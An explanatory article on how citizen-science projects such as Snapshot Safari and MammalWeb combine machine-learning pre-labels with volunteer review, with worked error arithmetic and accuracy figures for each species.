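# How Volunteers Check AI-Generated Labels, and Where the Errors Remain

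## How machine labels and volunteer checks are combined

In citizen science, members of the public volunteer in research, usually with professional scientists. They report birds and plants, transcribe old documents, or sort photographs and recordings into classes. Much of the sorting happens on Zooniverse, a website that hosts hundreds of projects. According to *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026), the site has nearly three million volunteers, who put in 1.6 million hours in 2023.

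Volunteers don't have enough time to classify all the data. Those in the original Galaxy Zoo, which sorts galaxies by shape, classified about one million galaxies, but upcoming telescopes will produce images of billions, as Fortson, Crowston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science*. In wildlife projects, motion-triggered cameras take many photographs of moving vegetation, according to the OECD's *Advancing the productivity of science with citizen science and artificial intelligence*, and someone has to go through them to find the animals.

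Many projects therefore first run a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from examples, over the data. The model adds a label, outline or other annotation to each item before anyone looks at it, which is called pre-labelling. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) reports that nearly a third of Zooniverse projects use machine learning. That figure includes projects that only train a model on the volunteers' finished work, so the share in which a machine's labels compete or combine with those of volunteers is probably smaller. When Zooniverse surveyed its volunteers about the practice, their main concern was that it might damage data quality. Whether it does depends a good deal on how a project combines the machine's labels with the volunteers'.

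### Four arrangements

Suppose a project needs to identify which photographs from a woodland camera show a fox. A model has already labelled every photograph "fox" or "no fox".

**The machine's label as a hidden extra vote.** Volunteers see only the photograph, not the model's label, a practice called blind review. The project then combines several volunteers' votes into a consensus label, counting the model's label as one more vote. In their 2024 overview, Fortson and colleagues describe some wildlife projects that weight this vote by the model's confidence score, a number estimating how likely its label is to be right. Once the votes settle the label, the project stops showing the photograph to volunteers, a step known as retirement. Counting the model's vote means that each photograph needs fewer volunteers, but the project accepts a wrong label when the volunteers and the model make the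 same mistake.

**The model filters the items people see.** It may remove empty photographs, or it may label the items on which its confidence is high and pass the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tests the second method on a different task, rating whether statements are factual. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate, and a majority vote of human raters on every item was 80.6% accurate. When people rated only the items on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy was 89.3%. People improved the result despite being less accurate overall, because they were right on 71.3% of those items, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Wrong labels with high confidence scores remain, because no person checks them. Fortson and colleagues also worry about losing chance discoveries, such as the "Green Peas", a class of small galaxies found through Galaxy Zoo, since people cannot notice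 something odd in an image they are never shown.

**People see the machine's answer and accept or correct it.** On Observation.org, a website where naturalists record plants and animals, a model suggests a species for each uploaded picture, and the user can edit the suggestion if it is wrong. *Narratives of epistemic agency in citizen science classification projects* (Ponti, Kasperowski and Gander, 2022) includes this as one of its cases. Accepting a suggestion takes a click, which makes the process fast but also makes accepting easier than disagreeing. A volunteer who is unsure also sees the machine's answer while deciding.

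**People search the machine's output for mistakes.** The machine produces one large object, such as a page of transcription or a map, and volunteers look for errors in it. They aren't asked about each part, and mistakes that no one notices remain. Unless the project logs what people have inspected, it cannot distinguish parts that someone checked from parts that nobody opened. MAIA, a tool for annotating seabed images that Ponti and colleagues also studied, shows how this differs from verification. Volunteers verify the objects that the model has marked and delete the false ones, but they have to search the whole image to find an animal that the model missed.

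Projects often mix these arrangements, for instance by discarding empty photographs automatically and then collecting blind votes on the rest.

### Measuring the errors

To count errors, a project needs answers that it can treat as correct. It can get these from a gold standard, which is a set of items that experts have labelled for this purpose. Mindcontrol, a project in which volunteers judge the quality of brain scans, built its gold standard from the ratings of its four best expert raters, using 100 images that the experts had passed and 100 that they had failed.

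In an example set of 100 woodland photographs, experts say that 20 show a fox. The model labels 25 as "fox", and 18 of those labels are right. Its precision, the share of its "fox" labels that are right, is 18 out of 25, or 72%. Its recall, the share of the real fox photographs that it labels "fox", is 18 out of 20, or 90%. It makes nine mistakes in total, wrongly labelling seven photographs "fox" and missing two that do show one.

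Precision depends on how common foxes are. If the project moves the camera to a wood where only two photographs in 100 show a fox, and mistakes other things for foxes at the same rate as before, the model will still find most of the foxes but add eight or nine false ones per 100 photographs. Precision then drops to about 17%. For the same reason, a gold standard split evenly between two classes, like Mindcontrol's, is good for measuring how often each class is mislabelled but doesn't directly measure precision in everyday use.

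A model's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often its labels are right. For example, if a model gives a score of 0.9 to a large batch of photographs, about 90% of those labels should be right. If only 70% are right, the model is overconfident, and a project that skips human review above 0.9 will let through three times as many errors as it expects.

A volunteer then checks the labels. One of the false foxes is a badger, and the volunteer accepts the label, which is an undercorrection. Another photograph shows a real fox, badly blurred, and the volunteer changes the label to "no fox", which is an overcorrection. In research on decisions made with AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. One cause of undercorrection is automation bias, the tendency to trust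 a machine's answer more than the evidence warrants. But a volunteer who cannot tell a blurred badger from a fox may accept the label without any special trust in machines, and would probably have got the photograph wrong in a blind review too.

### The error equation

When people review every machine label, a final label can be wrong in only two ways. Either the machine was wrong and the reviewer let it pass, or the machine was right and the reviewer spoiled it. So:

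final error = (machine error rate × share of wrong labels accepted) + (machine accuracy × share of right labels spoiled)

If a reviewer replaces one wrong label with another wrong one, the item belongs in the first term, since the error is still there.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 10% wrong. Reviewers fix 60% of the wrong labels but wrongly change 2% of the right ones. They leave 40 of the 100 wrong labels in place and introduce 18 new errors among the 900 right ones. The total falls from 100 errors to 58, most of which are machine errors that the reviewers accepted.

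If the same reviewers check 1,000 labels from a model that is wrong on only 1% of items, they leave 4 of the 10 wrong labels uncorrected and change about 20 of the 990 right ones to wrong ones. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 10 to about 24.

| Wrong machine labels per 1,000 | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
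| 32 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The middle row shows the break-even point. Review reduces the final error only when the machine's error rate is above *s* / (*s* + *c*), where *s* is the share of right labels that reviewers spoil and *c* is the share of wrong labels they catch. For these reviewers, that is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. If they check every label, the final error cannot fall below 2%, because they would spoil 2% of the labels even if the machine made no mistakes.

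The reviewers in this example are imaginary and fairly careful. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. In the equation's terms, they spoiled about 28% of the right answers and caught about 39% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on how the advice was presented, so they would have done better to accept every answer. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the machine were wrong more than about 42% of the time. The participants were paid adults with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and the task was hard for them. A volunteer who knows the local mammals should spoil far fewer labels, but the experiment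 shows that the second term of the equation can be the larger one.

A wider survey by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found similar results. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Their 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern. Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework*, however, states that researchers mostly find people and machines together produce better data than either alone. Both could be true, because results varied widely between the pooled experiments. Those in which people and AI divided the work tended to have better results, though Vaccaro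 and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory. Zooniverse projects often divide the work, and they usually collect several votes per item.

Majority voting prevents most overcorrection but does little about undercorrection. If three reviewers with the rates above vote on each label and make mistakes independently, the share of right labels spoiled falls from 2% to about 0.1%, because two people must make the same rare mistake. The share of wrong labels caught rises only from 60% to about 65%. With the 1% model, about 5 errors remain per 1,000 labels, half as many as the machine made by itself. With the 10% model, 36 remain, and 35 of those are machine errors that the reviewers accepted. Voting catches even fewer machine errors if all three reviewers miss the same difficult items.

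To know whether its review is working, a project has to measure both how often people correct wrong labels and how often they overturn right ones. How often people accept the machine's label is easier to measure, but it is a poor measure of whether the review is working. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right on 66.7% of cases and people who follow it on 66.7% of cases. With that same acceptance rate, the final accuracy is 100% if people override the AI exactly where it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only where it is right.

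The two rates may also differ in importance. According to the OECD essay, a model of where a species lives can tolerate a certain percentage of wrong records, but a single wrong record can seriously disrupt a system meant to give early warning of certain species. An early-warning project may reasonably accept some missed sightings to avoid false ones, or the reverse, depending on how much harm a false alarm would do.

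### How the volunteers' role changes

Volunteers' work changes as models improve over the life of a project. Ponti and colleagues reviewed published accounts of 12 projects and found that volunteers stepped in at three points. In the Milky Way project, which looks for bubbles in the gas between stars, volunteers identified patterns that the machine could not yet detect, and researchers trained a classifier on the results. On Observation.org, volunteers corrected wrong suggestions. In MAIA, they decided whether each candidate image from the model contained anything of interest. Experts did most of the validation in these projects.

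Ponti and colleagues also describe a rough order in which volunteers' tasks change as a model improves. Volunteers first supply labels to retrain a model that mostly fails, then correct its suggestions once it is good enough to make them, and finally handle the exceptional cases it misses when it works well. This evidence comes from the projects' own accounts, and Ponti and colleagues warn that successful projects are more likely to have been written up. The error equation still gives a reason to expect this order. A volunteer who checks every label removes many errors if the model is poor but adds some if it is very good. With a very good model, the volunteer is more useful on the few items where the model is likely to be wrong.

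Fortson and colleagues note that automation can leave volunteers with tasks that are too simple or too complex, and that handing interactions over to AI may be efficient for scientists but distance the public. They also say small projects can benefit, because a team with volunteers validating the output may not need the most sophisticated model. The arithmetic partly supports this. Review helps most when the model is mediocre, but volunteers still miss a large share of such a model's errors.

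### What agreement is worth

Many projects treat a label as settled when a person and the machine agree on it. Their agreement is evidence that the label is correct only to the extent that they could have disagreed.

In the fox example, the model mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs. If a volunteer reviews them without seeing the model's labels and also gets 10% wrong, independently of the model, the two agree on 820 photographs. Both are wrong on only 10 of those, an error rate of 1.2%, so in this case agreement is strong evidence that a label is correct.

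Now suppose the volunteer is just as accurate overall but finds the same photographs hard, so that half of the volunteer's 100 mistakes fall on photographs that the model also got wrong. The two now agree on 900 photographs, and 50 of those shared answers (5.6%) are wrong. They agree more often than before, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. Blind review doesn't fix this, because the shared mistakes come from problems in the photographs themselves, such as bad light or an animal half out of the frame.

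Showing volunteers the machine's answer has a similar effect. The reviewers in the earlier example accepted 882 right labels and 40 wrong ones, so 4.3% of the labels they agreed with were wrong. If a volunteer accepted every label, agreement would be 100%, and the error rate among the agreed labels would be the machine's own 10%. The volunteer's check would add no information, even though the labels would be recorded as human-approved.

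*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements, one in which people saw the AI's answer before deciding and one in which they didn't. It used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, faked videos, online reviews and other material. When the AI's answer was hidden, a person and the AI each gave an answer, and if the two matched, that answer was final. If they differed, a second person, who also hadn't seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it took more labour, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person, depending on the dataset.

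The independent version was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of items. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's correct advice after forming a different view adopted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. This is slightly worse than chance, which can happen when people and machines make mistakes on the same items. People who formed a correct view before seeing wrong advice kept their view 80% of the time.

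Errors of this sort do not appear in a project's list of disagreements, so someone has to look for them among the agreed labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a method for labelling historical documents, calls their frequency the silent error rate and estimates it by sending a random sample of the agreed items to human reviewers. In the fox example, a random sample of 100 of the 922 accepted labels should turn up about four errors. This works only if the people checking the sample cannot see the earlier labels and know the animals better than the first reviewers did. Otherwise they will tend to repeat the first reviewers' mistake and accept a badger as a fox.

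## Snapshot Safari: volunteers and a classifier on African wildlife photographs

Snapshot Serengeti is a wildlife survey in Serengeti National Park, Tanzania, where researchers have run about 225 automatic cameras since 2010. When heat and movement trigger a camera, it takes up to three photographs in about a second, which the researchers treat as a single observation, called a capture. In 2012 the survey became the first camera-trap project on Zooniverse. It has since grown into Snapshot Safari, a network of more than 50 surveys in six African countries. In the early years, volunteers labelled all the photographs. The team later added machine-learning models and tested the combined labels from volunteers and models against experts' labels.

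### Volunteers alone

For each capture, volunteers chose from a menu of 48 animals and groups or clicked "nothing here". The menu had no "I don't know" button, because people had overused one in an early trial. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) lists the rules for retiring a capture. Volunteers were no longer shown a capture once its first five votes were all "nothing here", it had ten such votes in total, ten people had named the same species, or 25 people had named any animal. The species with the most votes became the label.

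Experts agreed with 96.6% of these labels on 4,149 captures. In 30 of the 142 disagreements, the experts couldn't identify the capture either. In 42, the volunteers had named only one of two species, and in 65 they had named the wrong animal.

Images received an average of about 27 votes, more than they needed. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) found in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* that one volunteer was right about 85% of the time, five together 90% and ten together 95%. Accuracy levelled off near 98% after twenty. A single expert scored 96.6% against a panel's agreed answers.

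Volunteers eventually could not keep up with the new photographs. When the site opened, they cleared an 18-month backlog in three days. More than 120 other camera projects then joined Zooniverse over about a decade, and the number of volunteers grew more slowly than the number of projects. *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) reported that volunteers needed two or three months to label six months of Serengeti photographs. *Crowdsourcing, computing, and conservation* (Palmer, Huebner and colleagues, 2021) reported that a six-month batch was taking 452 days before the classifier was introduced. At that rate the project fell about nine months further behind with every batch. Around 80% of the captures in a typical survey are empty, so volunteers spent much of their effort on photographs with no animals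 in them.

### A model trained on the volunteers' labels

Norouzzadeh and colleagues used the volunteers' labels to train nine neural networks, a type of machine-learning model. The best network identified the species correctly in 93.8% of expert-labelled photographs, and the nine combined reached 94.9%. The researchers warned that such networks are biased towards common species. A network can score well by labelling most photographs "wildebeest" or "zebra" while learning very little about rare animals.

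Zooniverse's *Citizen science projects have a surprising new partner the computer* (2019) describes a trial that Marco Willi, a master's student at the University of Minnesota, ran with colleagues on photographs from South Africa. The trial retired a photograph as soon as one volunteer agreed with the machine. This rule sped up the identification of vehicles and bare vegetation by 43%. Snapshot Safari adopted more cautious rules.

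### From photograph to label

*Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes a system with two models. The team trained them on 3.66 million images from nine protected areas, 89% of them from the Serengeti.

One model, the detector, classifies each capture as empty or not. It was right on 96% of test captures. On the 74% where its confidence was at least 95%, it was right 99.5% of the time, which implies that it was right on about 86% of the rest.

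Volunteers then answer the same question. If the detector's label is "empty" and the first two volunteers agree with it, the project retires the capture. If either disagrees, three more people vote and the majority decides. Huebner (2019), in *Machine learning and citizen science…a winning combination!*, told volunteers that the two-vote rule applied whenever the detector's confidence in "empty" was 50% or more, because such labels had been right 99.6% of the time in simulations. The detector chooses between only two answers, and the higher-scoring one always gets at least 50%, so the rule covered every capture labelled empty.

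The most serious error here is an animal that the detector and both volunteers miss, because it loses an observation, while a wrong "animal" label only wastes some volunteer time. How often both volunteers miss an animal depends on the place and the camera. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (Egna, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) compared volunteers' labels in three projects. Accuracy was 97.9% in Snapshot Serengeti, 93.5% in a project in the Peruvian Amazon and 83.4% in Wildwatch Kenya, whose cameras took single photographs instead of bursts. False "empty" labels were nearly three times as common in open grassland as in woodland.

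Captures with animals go to a second model, the classifier, which identifies the species by giving a confidence score to each of 56 species or groups. On its test set, it was right on 89.4% of captures. It was at least 95% confident on about 70% of the captures, and 97.2% of those identifications were right. These figures imply that it was right on about 72% of the remaining captures.

Volunteers pick a species from a menu that offers example pictures, descriptions and a list of animals that people often confuse with it. Software compares their votes with the classifier's label as they arrive and applies these rules:

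- If the classifier's label is "wildebeest" with 80% confidence and the first five volunteers also choose wildebeest, the label stands. Zebras and impala have the same rule.
- The three most common species get a label after ten votes at most.
- For most other species, a capture retires at ten votes if at least half of them name the same animal, or at 15 votes if at least a quarter do.
- If no species has more than half of the votes after 15, the research team chooses the label.

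The last two rules overlap, so a capture whose leading species has between a quarter and half of 15 votes presumably leaves public circulation and then goes to the team.

The classifier's label reduces the number of volunteer votes needed to identify a wildebeest, but under the published rules it has little influence on the final label for a rare animal such as the caracal, a medium-sized wild cat. Ten or fifteen people vote on a caracal, and the most common answer normally becomes the label. The result is therefore close to what volunteers would have produced by themselves with fewer votes.

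### Whether volunteers saw the machine's label

Volunteers very likely classified the photographs without seeing the classifier's labels, though nobody on the team states this outright. Palmer and colleagues show a screen with the photograph on one side and the species menu on the other, with no machine label. A separate program, Caesar, compares the volunteers' votes with the classifier's predictions. In March 2019 a post on the Snapshot Serengeti blog told volunteers that nothing would change in how they classified, and two months later Huebner described the new retirement rules as working "behind the scenes". Huebner and colleagues do write that volunteers "supervised" the classifier and that people should know they are correcting its labels, which sounds as if volunteers could see them.

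In two related tasks, people did check the machine's work. In Willi's trial, users of the Zooniverse phone app swiped to agree or disagree with the machine. In Snapshot Focus, a side project, volunteers checked whether the machine had drawn a box around every animal. Huebner and colleagues' accuracy test did not cover either task.

If the review was blind, volunteers can't have accepted a species because the machine suggested it. But they had some idea of the earlier result, because a capture reaches the species menu only after the system has classified it as containing an animal. Someone looking at a brown blur there therefore has a reason to see an animal in it.

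### The test against experts

For their gold standard, Huebner and colleagues selected 6,000 Serengeti captures from 2015 to 2017. They included every available record of rare species and divided the rest evenly among the common ones. They then dropped 216 captures that the expert couldn't identify and 470 empty ones, which left 5,314 captures in 44 classes.

The classifier alone was wrong on 34.89% of them. After the volunteers voted, 8.73% of the final labels were wrong. If these are shares of all captures, the number of errors fell from about 1,854 to 464. Huebner and colleagues don't report how many of the 464 were machine errors left uncorrected and how many were new, but the totals limit both terms of the error equation. The votes corrected at least 75% of the wrong machine labels and replaced at most 13% of the right ones with wrong ones.

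Palmer and colleagues report that classification time fell from 452 days for one batch to 209 for another of similar size, though this was still slightly longer than the six months the cameras took to collect the second batch. These times also depend on volunteer turnout. After one online seminar in April 2020, for example, daily votes across the projects rose from 42,639 to 94,625. The average number of volunteers per Serengeti capture is therefore a better measure of the work saved, and it fell from 16.0 to 8.1.

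The results varied a great deal by species. This table gives the share of each animal's captures that received a wrong label.

| Animal | Machine alone | With volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5.63% | 1.25% |
| Wildebeest | 7.63% | 5.93% |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.24% | 9.5% |
| Cheetah | 37.95% | 4.82% |
| Leopard | 35.48% | 4.30% |
| Caracal | 82.76% | 3.45% |
| Steenbok | 100% | 48.57% |
| Aardwolf | 37.19% | 44.63% |

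Volunteers helped most with animals that are rare in the data but easy for a person to recognise. Of the 29 captures that the experts identified as caracals, the classifier mislabelled 24, usually as lions, but only one of the final labels was wrong. Caracals and lions are both tawny cats, but people can tell them apart by the ears and tail. Rarity affects the classifier less when an animal looks distinctive. Crested porcupines are also scarce in the training data, yet the classifier was wrong on only 5.15% of them, and the volunteers' votes removed those errors.

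The classifier missed every steenbok, a small antelope that is rare in the Serengeti, and nearly half still had the wrong label after the volunteers' vote. Steenbok wasn't on the original menu of 48 animals, so volunteers couldn't have labelled one in the early years. That may be part of the reason the classifier never learned to recognise it.

Huebner and colleagues attribute most of the classifier's failures to a lack of examples, listing only four training images of caracals and 13 of aardwolves. These counts are hard to reconcile with the project's own records, in which volunteers had identified 79 captures of caracals and 162 of aardwolves by May 2013. The lower counts may describe only part of the data. Either way, the classifier did worse on rare animals.

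### When volunteers agree on the wrong animal

For two animals, the final labels were less accurate than the classifier's. One was the aardwolf, a small, striped relative of the hyenas. The percentages are consistent with 45 classifier errors and 54 final errors in 121 captures, so in at least nine captures the vote replaced a correct label with a wrong one. So many volunteers chose "striped hyena" that it often won the vote. This is overcorrection, although the volunteers probably never saw the classifier's label.

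Adding votes helps when only a minority of volunteers would make a mistake, but it makes the wrong answer more likely when most of them would. Suppose 60% of volunteers would take a particular aardwolf for a striped hyena. A majority of five volunteers would get it wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 15 would do so 79% of the time. In the 2016 analysis by Swanson and colleagues, accuracy for striped hyenas remained low even after 30 votes.

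Huebner and colleagues suggest that volunteers are eager to see striped hyenas and so report too many. This fits the errors in the 2016 analysis, where volunteers tended to report striped hyenas that weren't there and to miss aardwolves. But the team didn't test the explanation, and the same pattern would appear if more volunteers had heard of hyenas than of aardwolves. The photographs are also difficult. Many were taken at night and don't show the tail, and Huebner and colleagues acknowledge that experts can struggle with them too.

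The other reversal was for Thomson's gazelle, the third most common species in the training data. Volunteers confused it with Grant's gazelle and impala, which live in the same places. The percentages are consistent with 16 machine errors and 21 final errors in 221 captures, so the reversal may be a difference of only five captures, which could be due to chance.

The final error rate of 9.5% is more puzzling than the reversal. When volunteers worked alone, Swanson and colleagues found only two errors in 199 captures of Thomson's gazelles in their 2015 check. The usual mistake then was to label a Grant's gazelle as a Thomson's. Huebner and colleagues say they don't know why Thomson's gazelle drew so many wrong answers. The ten-vote limit for the most common species may have contributed. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also have been correct, with the mistake in the expert's label.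 The paper's list of contributions names only Palmer as having classified the gold standard, and single experts were wrong 3.4% of the time in the 2016 study.

Disagreement among volunteers gives some warning of a wrong label. Swanson and colleagues measured it with Pielou's evenness index:

evenness = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *S*

Here *S* is the number of species that volunteers named, and *p*ᵢ is the share of votes for species *i*. Evenness is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split equally. A vote of nine to one gives 0.47, and a vote of six to four gives 0.97. In the 2016 study, 99.8% of labels with an evenness below 0.5 were right, compared with 71% of those above 0.75.

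Huebner and colleagues advise researchers to check any capture on which fewer than 60% of volunteers agree. They also recommend reviewing species with known look-alikes, because volunteers sometimes agree on the wrong one. A project could also use the classifier to flag possible errors, for example by sending an expert any capture that the classifier labels "aardwolf" but volunteers label "striped hyena". Uncorrected mistakes may spread because the team retrains the model on the volunteers' labels, so a mislabelled aardwolf becomes a training example of a hyena.

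### What the headline figure measures

The gold standard deliberately overrepresents rare animals, so the fall from 34.89% to 8.73% doesn't describe ordinary Serengeti photographs. Based on the percentages, it seems to have included roughly 90 captures of leopards and 120 of wildebeest, while the volunteers' records for 2010 to 2013 contain 228 and 100,660, respectively.

The classifier's error rate was 10.6% on its own test set and 34.89% on the gold standard. For common animals, the rates on the two tests were similar, at 6% and 7.63% for wildebeest and 7% and 5.63% for zebras. Most of the overall difference therefore seems to come from the gold standard's larger share of rare species.

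Wildebeest, zebras and Thomson's gazelles make up about two-thirds of the animal captures in the 2010 to 2013 records. Weighted by how often each species appears there, their average error rate is 6.9% for the machine alone and 5.1% with volunteers. The volunteers' votes therefore removed about a quarter of the machine's errors for these species, compared with three-quarters in the headline result.

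A small change in the error rate for a common animal can also affect more labels than a large change for a rare one. If the gold-standard error rates applied to the same records, adding volunteers would produce about 940 more wrong labels on Thomson's gazelles and remove about 130 on caracals and leopards combined. Volunteers would still be worth using in a study of leopards, because the machine alone would miss more than a third of them.

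The species rates measure recall, not precision. Precision could be much lower for an animal as rare as the leopard, as in the fox example. The test also leaves out the empty captures, so it can't measure how often the system reported an animal where there was none. Because the team selected captures largely by their recorded species, animals that the system had missed and labelled "empty" are probably under-represented.

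### What the machine added

Huebner and colleagues compared the machine alone with the machine and volunteers together, but didn't have volunteers label the same captures without the machine. The test therefore shows that volunteers improve on the machine's labels, but not whether the machine makes volunteers more accurate.

The closest available comparison is the 2016 study, which included a sample of 5,558 images with extra rare species. Volunteers working alone were wrong on 225 of the 5,506 images that experts could identify, or 4.1%. This is less than half of 8.73%, but the difference can't fairly be attributed to the machine, because the 2016 sample probably contained a smaller share of rare animals and its images had received about 27 votes each. Still, nothing in these results suggests that adding the machine made the labels more accurate than volunteers' own. The machine's main benefit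 was probably speed.

Even some of the speed might have been possible without the classifier. Volunteers alone reached 95% accuracy with ten votes. After five votes, images with an evenness of 0.5 or less were at least 99% likely to have the right label. The team could have saved many votes by stopping early when volunteers agreed. To find out how much the classifier adds, the team would have to run the same captures through the same stopping rules with and without the machine's label.

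### Newer classifiers

Snapshot Safari first used its classifier in 2018, so the 34.89% error rate doesn't show how accurate current models are. *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images* (2025) describes a later method that improved species identification by pasting animals from one photograph into another to create more training examples. The paper draws on a set of 74,616 Serengeti images with boxes marking individual animals.

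According to *From pixels to conservation* (2026), a review of automated monitoring of rare and endangered wildlife, the Serengeti photographs remain a primary benchmark, but models trained on them still often fail elsewhere. Most of Snapshot Safari's training images came from the Serengeti, while many of its cameras are in southern African parks with different vegetation. The 2018 classifier was tested on 5,314 captures, all from the Serengeti, so it probably made more mistakes at the other sites.

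As classifiers improve, projects that want to stop asking volunteers about common animals will have to decide species by species. Huebner and colleagues suggest that stopping may already be reasonable for the most common ones. In their results, however, the machine had similar error rates for zebras (5.63%) and Thomson's gazelles (7.24%), but the volunteers' votes removed more than three-quarters of the errors on zebras and, on balance, none on the gazelles.

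## MammalWeb: accepting a label when volunteer and machine agree

MammalWeb is a British project in which volunteers set up camera traps and identify the mammals in the photographs. It started in north-east England in 2015 and has since expanded nationally. British wildlife attracts fewer volunteers than lions and elephants do, so the project has good reason to collect only as many identifications as it needs.

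One way to reduce the number of votes needed is to accept a label as soon as one volunteer agrees with the classifier, as Marco Willi's trial did. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, tested how accurate such labels would be and how many photographs they would cover.

### Three sources of labels

The test used 4,849 sequences, which are equivalent to Snapshot Safari's captures. Most came from cameras at 50 schools. Registered volunteers, museum visitors and a classifier had each labelled every sequence separately.

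Registered volunteers have a MammalWeb account and seek out the task. On average, 6.7 of them labelled each sequence. Museum visitors used five touch screens at the Great North Museum: Hancock in Newcastle and needed no account. Many had probably come to see the cast of a *Diplodocus* skeleton on display there in 2019. The visitors gave an average of 8.1 labels per sequence.

The classifier was the UK Mammals model from Conservation AI, a platform developed at Liverpool John Moores University. The model labels single photographs, so for each sequence the researchers used the label with the highest confidence score. As the gold standard, they used labels from experts, mostly researchers affiliated with the project.

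| Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Registered volunteers, most common answer | 97% |
| First registered volunteer to label the sequence | 95% |
| Classifier | 78% |
| Museum visitors, most common answer | 71% |
| Museum visitors, single answers | 55% |

The 97% and 95% aren't quite comparable because the researchers calculated the consensus without sequences that had only one vote or those where the vote stayed tied. Across all the sequences, the first volunteer gave slightly more correct labels than the consensus did, but also more wrong ones.

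Museum visitors named an average of 3.1 species per sequence and registered volunteers named 1.35, although almost every sequence with an animal contained only one species. A label needed about 12 votes from visitors to be 95% likely to be right, compared with six from registered volunteers.

The classifier did worse than its developers' tests had suggested. Sharpe and colleagues think this is because the photographs came from many sites that weren't in its training data. The classifier also had no labels for brown hares, stoats, horses, brown rats or small rodents, so it could never identify these animals correctly.

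### Three agreement rules

The researchers then looked only at the sequences on which the classifier agreed with people. They did this separately for the first registered volunteer, the registered consensus and the museum visitors' consensus. The error counts below are estimates from the rounded accuracies.

| Who must agree with the classifier | Sequences agreed | Share of all 4,849 | Accuracy of agreed labels | Wrong labels accepted |
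|---|---|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 3,676 | 76% | 96% | about 150 |
| Registered consensus | 3,321 | 68% | 97% | about 100 |
| Museum visitors' consensus | 1,713 | 35% | 98% | about 35 |

Accuracy rises down the table as coverage falls. When a label is accepted because the first registered volunteer agrees with the machine, about a quarter of the sequences (1,173) still need review. Roughly 150 of the accepted labels are wrong, and nothing would flag them for a second look.

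The rule with the museum visitors has the highest accuracy, but it leaves 3,136 sequences for someone else to label. Sharpe and colleagues suggest sending these to registered volunteers.

### How much the machine's agreement adds

When a volunteer and the classifier agree, the agreed label is the volunteer's own, so the classifier doesn't correct any of these labels. It only helps to select which of the volunteer's labels to accept without further checks. This selection didn't work very well, since agreed labels were 96% accurate, compared with 95% for the first registered volunteer's labels.

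The first volunteer to label each sequence was wrong on about 240 of 4,849, and the classifier gave the same wrong label for about 150 of those, or roughly 60%. When the volunteer was right, the classifier agreed 77% of the time. The same photographs must have been hard for both, because if their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 50 or 60 sequences, often with different wrong answers.

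Disagreement wasn't a strong sign of volunteer error either. The same figures suggest that the volunteer was right on about nine in ten of the sequences where the classifier disagreed. This estimate is rough because the published accuracies aren't quite consistent. They imply that the volunteer was right on about 1,080 of the disagreements and the classifier on about 250, but these add up to more than the 1,173 disagreements recorded. Perhaps the classifier's 78% accuracy excludes species it has no label for.

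The rule could still save a lot of work. If reviewers resolved every disagreement correctly, about 150 errors would remain in 4,849 labels. That is 97% accuracy, the same as the registered consensus. If each disputed sequence received the usual 6.7 votes and each agreed sequence only one, the project would need about a third as many votes as it collected. So for registered volunteers, the benefit of the classifier is speed, as it probably was in Snapshot Safari.

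There is less reason to require the classifier to agree with the registered consensus. The consensus alone is 97% accurate, and the labels on which both agree are also 97% accurate but cover only 68% of the sequences.

Agreement helps much more with museum visitors. Their consensus was right 71% of the time overall and 98% of the time when the classifier agreed. This is probably because visitors' mistakes were scattered. The classifier will rarely pick the same wrong animal as someone choosing more or less at random from a long menu. Registered volunteers make fewer mistakes, but theirs seem to be the kind that a classifier also makes.

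The two sets of agreed labels contain different photographs, so the museum set's higher score doesn't mean that museum visitors and a classifier produce better labels than registered volunteers and a classifier. About 39% of the labels on which the classifier and the first registered volunteer agreed were "nothing", meaning that the sequence contained no animal, compared with at most 9% in the museum set. "Nothing" is the label most often wrong, so a set with fewer "nothing" labels will score higher even if the labellers are no better.

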